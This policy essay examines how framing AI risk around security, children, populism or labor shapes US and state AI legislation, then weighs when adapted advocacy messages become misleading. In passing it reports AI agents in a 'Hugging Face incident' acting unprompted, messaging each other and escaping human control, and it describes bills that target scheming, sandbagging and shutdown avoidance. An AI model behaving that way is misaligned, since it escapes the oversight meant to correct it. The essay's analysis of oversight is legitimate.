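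Tests of hacking ability fit the security framing well and need no vote in Congress. But they measure how well a model can break into a computer when told to, whereas the Hugging Face incident alarmed people because nobody had told the agents to do it. Trump signed the order before that incident, so the White House didn't choose hacking tests in response to it. The White House had a chance to broaden the tests afterwards, but without the text, outsiders can't check whether it did.

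### Children: age checks, liability and audits

Framing AI risk as a danger to children can lead to very different laws. An age check limits who may use a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. Liability for harm to children gives the company a financial reason to make the chatbot safer. An audit requirement goes further by letting outsiders examine the company's records and safeguards before anyone is hurt.

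Liability works less well for the worst risks. A company that expects to pay $50 million when its chatbot harms a child will spend money to prevent that. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one. Audits don't depend on a company's ability to pay, but someone who knows how to check whether a chatbot flirts with teenagers doesn't necessarily know how to check whether a model hides its abilities from testers.

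So far the narrower measures have done better. Colorado's chatbot law passed with its long list of exemptions, while Doug Fiefia's broader bill failed in Utah. Only the weaker version of the Kids Online Safety Act passed a chamber of Congress.

Lawmakers choosing the easiest measure that fits the framing would produce these results, but lobbying by Google and opposition from the White House could also explain them. The FRONTIER Act shows the danger more directly, because it would spare state laws protecting minors but block new state laws on audits and incident reports. A member of Congress who had promised only to protect children could vote for it without breaking that promise.

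### Populism: federal testing with Josh Hawley

In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. They did so despite White House warnings that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), attacks Big Tech and says the program would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections.

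The bill itself is much more concerned with loss of control than that description suggests. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the program would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes:

- loss of control
- use of AI as a weapon by an adversary
- threats to critical infrastructure
- "scheming behavior", such as hiding abilities or trying to avoid a shutdown
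- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets

The last item looks like a concession needed to form a populist coalition. Testers can put a model in a simulated computer network and see whether it tries to escape, but no similar test will show what it would do to wages in Missouri. The Department of Energy also knows far more about nuclear weapons than about hiring. Still, the item adds to the testers' work without removing anything they would need for studying loss of control.

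The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill doesn't require a system to pass the tests. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for, so it could release a model that did badly in every test. The testers would send the developer a report and recommend ways to contain the risks, but they couldn't enforce their recommendations.

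The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could apply to a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French. Without a narrower rule, thousands of trivial failures could make it hard to find the few that matter.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, possibly including licensing. The program would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

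A populist campaign against Big Tech produced a bill that directly addresses loss of control, with testing and a version of incident monitoring. This suggests that the framing doesn't have to weaken the policy. The example is less encouraging about passing laws, since by June 2026 the bill had only been referred to a Senate committee, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

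### Labor left: Sanders moves toward a ban

Sanders began 2026 with a bill much closer to what one would expect from the labor left. In March he proposed halting construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed national rules on AI safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labor standards, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He defended the bill partly by quoting AI leaders' own statements about slowing down in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

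The March bill shows how a coalition can make a safety demand harder to meet. Even if Congress agreed on how to test AI models, a dispute over electricity bills could keep the construction ban in place or give senators a reason to reject the whole package. But Sanders has cared about wages and utility bills for decades, so he didn't need new allies to include them in the bill. It had no cosponsors by late April. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that opposition to data centers gave him an unusual ally in Steve Bannon.

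In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They still blamed the rich, promising to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the measures they listed deal with dangerous AI and contain nothing about pay, layoffs or electricity:

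- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
- government approval before a company deploys an advanced system
- monitoring of the most advanced systems at every stage, including training
- up to 20 years in prison for some violations
- work toward international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere

The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Of the cases here, only this bill would limit training, and it also covers testing and shutdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. This is another sign that its support doesn't come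 only from the labor left.

Some of the bill's terms may be too broad to become law. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people, for example by bluffing in a game. Opponents could therefore argue that the bill bans ordinary products, although Casar says it wouldn't pause all AI.

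Between March and September, Sanders moved toward the measures that would do the most to address loss of control, the opposite of what one would expect from policy drift. The most obvious reason is the Hugging Face incident. In his September announcement, he quoted messages the agents sent one another and cited other cases of AI escaping human control.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The group works with Republicans, and its position may have drifted to keep their support, or it may think a ban would be bad policy. A record of what the group wanted before it chose its allies could show which explanation is right, but his statement alone can't.

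The bill is still in committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers by then, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill's sponsors had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won. Trump would probably veto it, since he has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Democrats might also prefer a milder bill, because few voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey chose a ban when guardrails were the alternative.

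In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders warned about extinction but also about jobs, privacy, children and democracy. Supporters drawn by any one of these concerns may want the new bill to include measures that address it. Comparing the January text with the September one will be an unusually direct way to see whether a broader coalition changes the policy.

### Can laws about present harms build useful institutions?

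Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation think campaigners can turn drift to their advantage. They argue that public anger about a present harm, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide, can lead to four kinds of measure that would also help against catastrophe:

- mandatory safety testing before release
- independent audits
- liability
- transparency rules and whistleblower protection

Once a government has hired testers and given auditors legal access to companies, it can have them check for other dangers. The public also sees AI as several connected problems, so complaints about work, relationships and misinformation could together lead to demand for broader rules. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of one subject, "the environment".

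American air pollution law is a precedent for their argument. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly because of smog and other pollution that people could see and breathe. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act's definition of an air pollutant was broad enough to include greenhouse gases, so an agency created to deal with one problem could act on a much larger one. But in 2022 the court limited how far the agency could go in moving power plants away from coal. A law written for a present harm can be applied to a future one if its terms are broad, though opponents will argue that Congress never meant it to be.

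Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stop at age restrictions, parental controls or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without giving the government any new ability to deal with AI. Companies could also fight back by calling the whole subject a moral panic. Campaigners would therefore have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader oversight, and keep going after the first law passes.

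These cases support the warning from Trippenbach and colleagues more than the hope that a law about a present harm will grow into something larger. Colorado's exemptions and the FRONTIER Act's separation of child protection from audits are close to what they feared. A layoff-reporting law would give the Labor Department experience in counting lost jobs, which is little help in testing a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create the right kind of institution, but it isn't an example of that growth, because the senators started with the dangers of advanced AI and then added labor markets.

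The British institute developed in the opposite direction. The government founded it in 2023 to study advanced AI, and only later asked it to work on fraud and images of child sexual abuse. This counts against the claim that public pressure over everyday harms has to come first. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that governments need public pressure to act against powerful companies, and that a research institute imposes little on anyone. The American center also depends on voluntary agreements. The Hawley-Blumenthal and Sanders bills would impose real duties, and neither has left committee.

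None of these cases includes an agency that began by regulating a present harm from AI and later took on loss of control. Such an expansion is still plausible, since most AI laws are only a year or two old and agencies take longer than that to grow. Campaigners who rely on it would do better to put the powers the agency would need later into the first law. For example, a child safety bill could let auditors examine "serious risks to the public" instead of only risks to minors.

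### Telling drift from elections and lobbying

To show that a framing caused policy drift, it isn't enough to show that a campaign talked about children and got a weak law. It might have got the same law with any other message. Each rival explanation would leave somewhat different evidence:

| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Framing | Lawmakers drop duties that the campaign's message doesn't justify, even where companies didn't object and the same party stayed in power |
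| Elections | Policy changes soon after a new government takes office, whatever message campaigners used |
| Lobbying | Lawmakers drop the duties that cost companies most, including those that fit the message well |
| Incidents | Bills with different framings gain similar measures soon after the same event |

By this standard, the renamed institutes are weak evidence of drift. Britain's Labour government had been in office for seven months when it renamed its institute, and Trump had been president for less than five months when his administration renamed the American one. Both leaders had reasons to talk about growth and security even if no safety campaigner had done so first. Sanders's move toward a ban fits the last row better. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports another example that fits, a letter in which ten House members from both parties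 cited escaped AI agents and asked for faster action on oversight bills.

State legislatures could provide better evidence because they consider so many AI bills. Researchers could record the main reason each sponsor gave, and which of the six useful measures were in the first draft and which in the final version. They could then compare states controlled by the same party where technology companies spent similar amounts. Drafts, amendments and emails released under public records laws would sometimes show who asked to remove a duty and why.

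Even in a large comparison, the policy a legislator wants may determine the framing, since one who wants only an age check will naturally talk about children. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning legislative staff to read one of two memos, which give the same facts about AI but stress either children or security, and asking which measures they would put in a bill. But staff are hard to recruit, and with 200 of them the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

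Before choosing a message, a campaign group can write down the measures it wants, which of them it would give up, and what evidence would change its mind. If two years later the group has dropped audits from its list and none of that evidence has appeared, it has good reason to suspect that its coalition influenced the change.

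## When adapting a message becomes misleading

A campaign group that has written down what it wants can also check its speeches against the list. Suppose one of its advocates thinks loss of control is by far the greatest danger from AI and wants a law limiting how companies train their most powerful models. She also worries a good deal about what chatbots do to children. She thinks layoffs are a real problem but a minor one by comparison. She could adapt her message in four ways:

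- She stresses a true concern that she holds, by telling parents about children whom chatbots have harmed.
- She stresses a true concern that she finds minor, by talking to workers about layoffs.
- She implies a false size or cause of a risk, by telling workers that AI will soon take most of their jobs or by blaming it for layoffs that had another cause.
- She hides the policy she wants, by asking parents to support a "child safety bill" without mentioning that most of it limits training.

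Few people would object to what she tells the parents about chatbots. Exaggerating the layoffs misleads people about the world, and hiding what is in the bill misleads them about what they are supporting. Advocates disagree mainly about the honest speech on layoffs, where everything she says may be true but she cares much more about something else.

One defense of such a speech is that every speaker has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a similar defense of surgeons, who have to mention either an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate first. It replies that a man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview. Similarly, a ten-minute limit forces the advocate to omit things but doesn't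 excuse her for choosing omissions that mislead.

### Four tests

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, so no single rule can settle every case. Four tests together catch most of the ways in which a message can mislead:

1. Every claim in it is true.
2. The weight it gives a risk matches the evidence.
3. The speaker could say it in front of the other party's audience.
4. The listener would not feel deceived on learning the speaker's main reason.

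The argument for the truth test is that listeners rely on a speaker's claims to decide what to support, so a false claim takes part of that decision away from them. But a speaker can also mislead people with true claims, which psychologists call paltering. For example, if a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had engine trouble, the seller can reply that it ran well yesterday in freezing weather. The buyer will probably conclude that the engine is sound, though the seller has avoided the question.

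The weight test deals with this problem, because people judge the size of a risk from how a speaker describes it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarizes the philosopher Robert Noggle's influential theory that manipulators try to make people believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves think is unjustified. By this standard, an advocate who expects few layoffs but tries to terrify a union about them is manipulating its members, even if many layoffs follow. She can still spend the whole speech on jobs, because the test concerns how likely, how large and how well established she makes the risk sound.

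The third test resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. The advocate can discuss different topics with Republicans and Democrats, but she shouldn't have to hope that neither hears what she told the other. She fails the test if she makes contradictory promises or shows contempt for people outside the room, as Geoffrey Miller did with his insults at NatCon. It is the least reliable of the four as a test of honesty, because a sincere partisan may believe every harsh thing she says about the other party. It is still useful to anyone who needs votes from both parties, because someone in the audience will probably record what she says.

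The fourth test is for messages in which every statement is accurate but the purpose is hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. But people usually notice a guilt trip, which is still manipulative. Radim Belohrad suggests that the manipulator may be hiding the intention instead. This fits political advocacy better, because everyone in a union hall knows the advocate wants to persuade them but may not know what she is ultimately trying to achieve.

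Some people feel deceived by almost anything, so the fourth test needs a limit. A sensible limit is to ask whether her main reason would give a reasonable listener cause to reconsider. It also matters how easily the listener could have learned that reason. The Alliance for Secure AI runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI, and in November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing AI companies to freeze new models because of catastrophic risk. Someone who knew only about the job count might have been surprised by the lawsuit. But the group has warned about advanced AI since its first advertisements in 2025, so it wasn't hiding its concerns.

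### A church, a union and a defense committee

The table shows how the advocate, who isn't religious, might speak to three audiences. She wants limits on training in each case.

| Audience | A version that passes | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative church | "I don't share your faith, but I agree that some decisions belong to people and not to machines. My biggest worry is that companies are building AI they may not be able to control. Please ask your senator to support limits on it." | "Our Lord warned us about false gods. Atheists in California are building AI to destroy our faith. Ask your senator to stop them." |
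| Union | "OpenAI says it wants AI that can outdo people at most paid work. Nobody knows how soon that could happen. I'll support your demand for notice before layoffs. What worries me even more is AI that nobody can shut down, and I hope you'll support limits on that." | "AI cost this plant 200 jobs last spring, and it will take half of the rest by 2028. Limits on training are the only thing that can save them." |
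| Defense committee | "Hostile governments could use AI to attack our power grid, and AI could also do damage that nobody ordered. I want the government to test for both. I also want limits on training. They would slow American companies, so I want China to accept them too." | "Chinese hackers have already broken into American infrastructure, and AI can help them do more. Please pass this bill to test AI models." |

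In the failing church message, the advocate pretends to be a believer and falsely claims that AI companies are trying to destroy people's faith. She also couldn't give that message to an audience of California Democrats. The passing version follows advice from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought people could argue from beliefs they don't share as long as they say so. His rule is useful for moral reframing in general. The speaker can show a church that its own teaching supports limits on AI without pretending that the teaching persuaded her.

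In the union example, suppose that the plant cut the 200 jobs because it lost its largest customer and that the advocate has no evidence for her forecast. The failing message then gets both the cause and the size of the risk wrong. It also overstates what limits on training future models would do, since they wouldn't stop a company from replacing workers with the models it already has.

The failing message to the committee is harder to spot because every claim in it is true, it doesn't exaggerate, and she could say it to either party. But suppose it omits that the bill would also let the testers halt training, which is why she supports it. A senator who voted for the bill to protect the power grid would have good reason to feel deceived when the government stopped an American company's project. If his staff found the clause before the vote, they would be unlikely to trust her next bill.

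### How much she has to volunteer

In all three passing versions, the advocate mentions her main worry. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks advocates should always do this, for practical as well as moral reasons. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people argue badly for a concern they consider secondary, because their arguments have the same weaknesses that made them consider it secondary. Listeners then decide the speaker is either confused or hiding something. He also thinks leaving out the main worry leaves the public unprepared, since a society can't stop a race to superintelligence if it doesn't know the race is happening, and there may be no time to move people gradually from familiar issues to this one.

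Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that talking only about lesser risks "spends down future credibility". An official who hears only about bioweapons from someone this year may be exasperated when that person returns next year to say that everyone is going to die.

Soares supports this with a story about a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the strongest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself until it wiped out humanity, which he thought could start within three years. The guests had hidden their main worry from someone who already shared it. But this was only one dinner, and as skeptics have told Soares, officials may say what they think their supporters want to hear.

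Two supporters of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew opposite lessons from its failure. One of its drafters concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares, who had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, concluded that it was too timid. He thinks politicians took it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, partly because anyone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual safety reports. He admits that the events fit both explanations.

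In 2023, Leahy and Gabe made the harsher moral argument that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. They were criticizing safety advocates who privately wanted AI companies to stop but publicly endorsed the companies' plans for continuing with safeguards. They also complained that when many people keep quiet, those who openly call for a stop look like a small minority. This seems a better argument than calling silence a lie, because it identifies people whom the silence harms.

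A reader called Daniel replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The campaign would be dishonest only if that person misled people elsewhere about wanting $20. By the same reasoning, an advocate can honestly ask for AI testing while preferring a halt to AI development, provided she doesn't deny that preference.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed with Soares in the discussion below *A case for courage*. He called it "obviously false" that people in politics should always present an issue the way they see it, and he thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack. But he also said people should state their concerns plainly when asked. Soares is happy to work with a senator who rejects his main worry, as long as the senator has heard it. So they disagree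 mostly about what people should say before they are asked.

Those who agree with Shlegeris can point out that people in most coalitions have different reasons for supporting the same thing. One neighbor may want a stop sign because of her children and another because of the noise, and neither has to tell the other which reason matters more. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* describes a similar advantage in AI, where worries about children have pushed safety up the agenda for campaigners with other concerns too.

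The comparison with the stop sign works because the sign really does protect the children. Similarly, when an advocate asks a union to support notice before layoffs, the workers get what she promised whatever her private motive, so she doesn't have to tell them which risks worry her most. But if she asks them to support limits on AI training to save their jobs, the reason she gives doesn't support the policy well, and they need to know her real one to decide whether to help. Soares is therefore right about campaigns for a halt, where the advocate's main reason is also the main argument for the policy. He asks for more than honesty requires when the policy makes sense for the listener's own reasons.

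### What happens when people find out

The closest real case is the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety groups in California to support its proposals in early 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the coalition's outreach and website did not mention OpenAI, its biggest funder. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. The leader didn't want to call it outright lying but said the emails were "pretty misleading".

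According to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, at least two groups left the coalition after learning who funded it, even though a local newspaper had described its priorities as vague but fairly uncontroversial. They seem to have objected more to the funder than to the proposals. Their reaction is understandable, because knowing who is behind a proposal helps people look for hidden problems in it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had joined others in urging OpenAI to withdraw a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. Still, two departures are not many, and a company that hides its funding probably causes more anger than an advocate who doesn't mention her biggest worry.

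Opponents also react to campaigners' motives. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their intellectual honesty. He is much more critical of organizations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Ng wants fewer limits on AI development, so no choice of message was likely to win him over. But his complaint shows how opponents can use published message tests to argue that campaigners picked their concerns from a poll.

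Being candid doesn't prevent such accusations. OpenAI has subpoenaed several small advocacy groups that criticized it, saying it wants to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of those groups, said the company seemed unable to believe that Encode's members "actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, claims that the child safety language in Doug Fiefia's Utah bill disguised a donor's agenda. But the bill openly required the largest AI developers to produce safety plans as well as child protection plans. Groups can make these attacks less effective by naming their funders before anyone else does.

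Research on negotiation provides better evidence about deception. In 2017 Todd Rogers and his colleagues published experiments on paltering, in which some negotiators misled the other side using only true statements. These negotiators tended to get better deals than honest ones, but they were more likely to end up with no deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out. They defended themselves by saying they had told the truth, but the people they had misled cared about the false impression.

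These results may overstate the anger the advocate would face, because she may want much the same law as her audience, whereas a negotiator wants something from the other side. Still, people judged paltering most harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. If a union member asks whether layoffs are really what worries her most about AI, she would do better to say no and explain than to answer with another true fact about layoffs.
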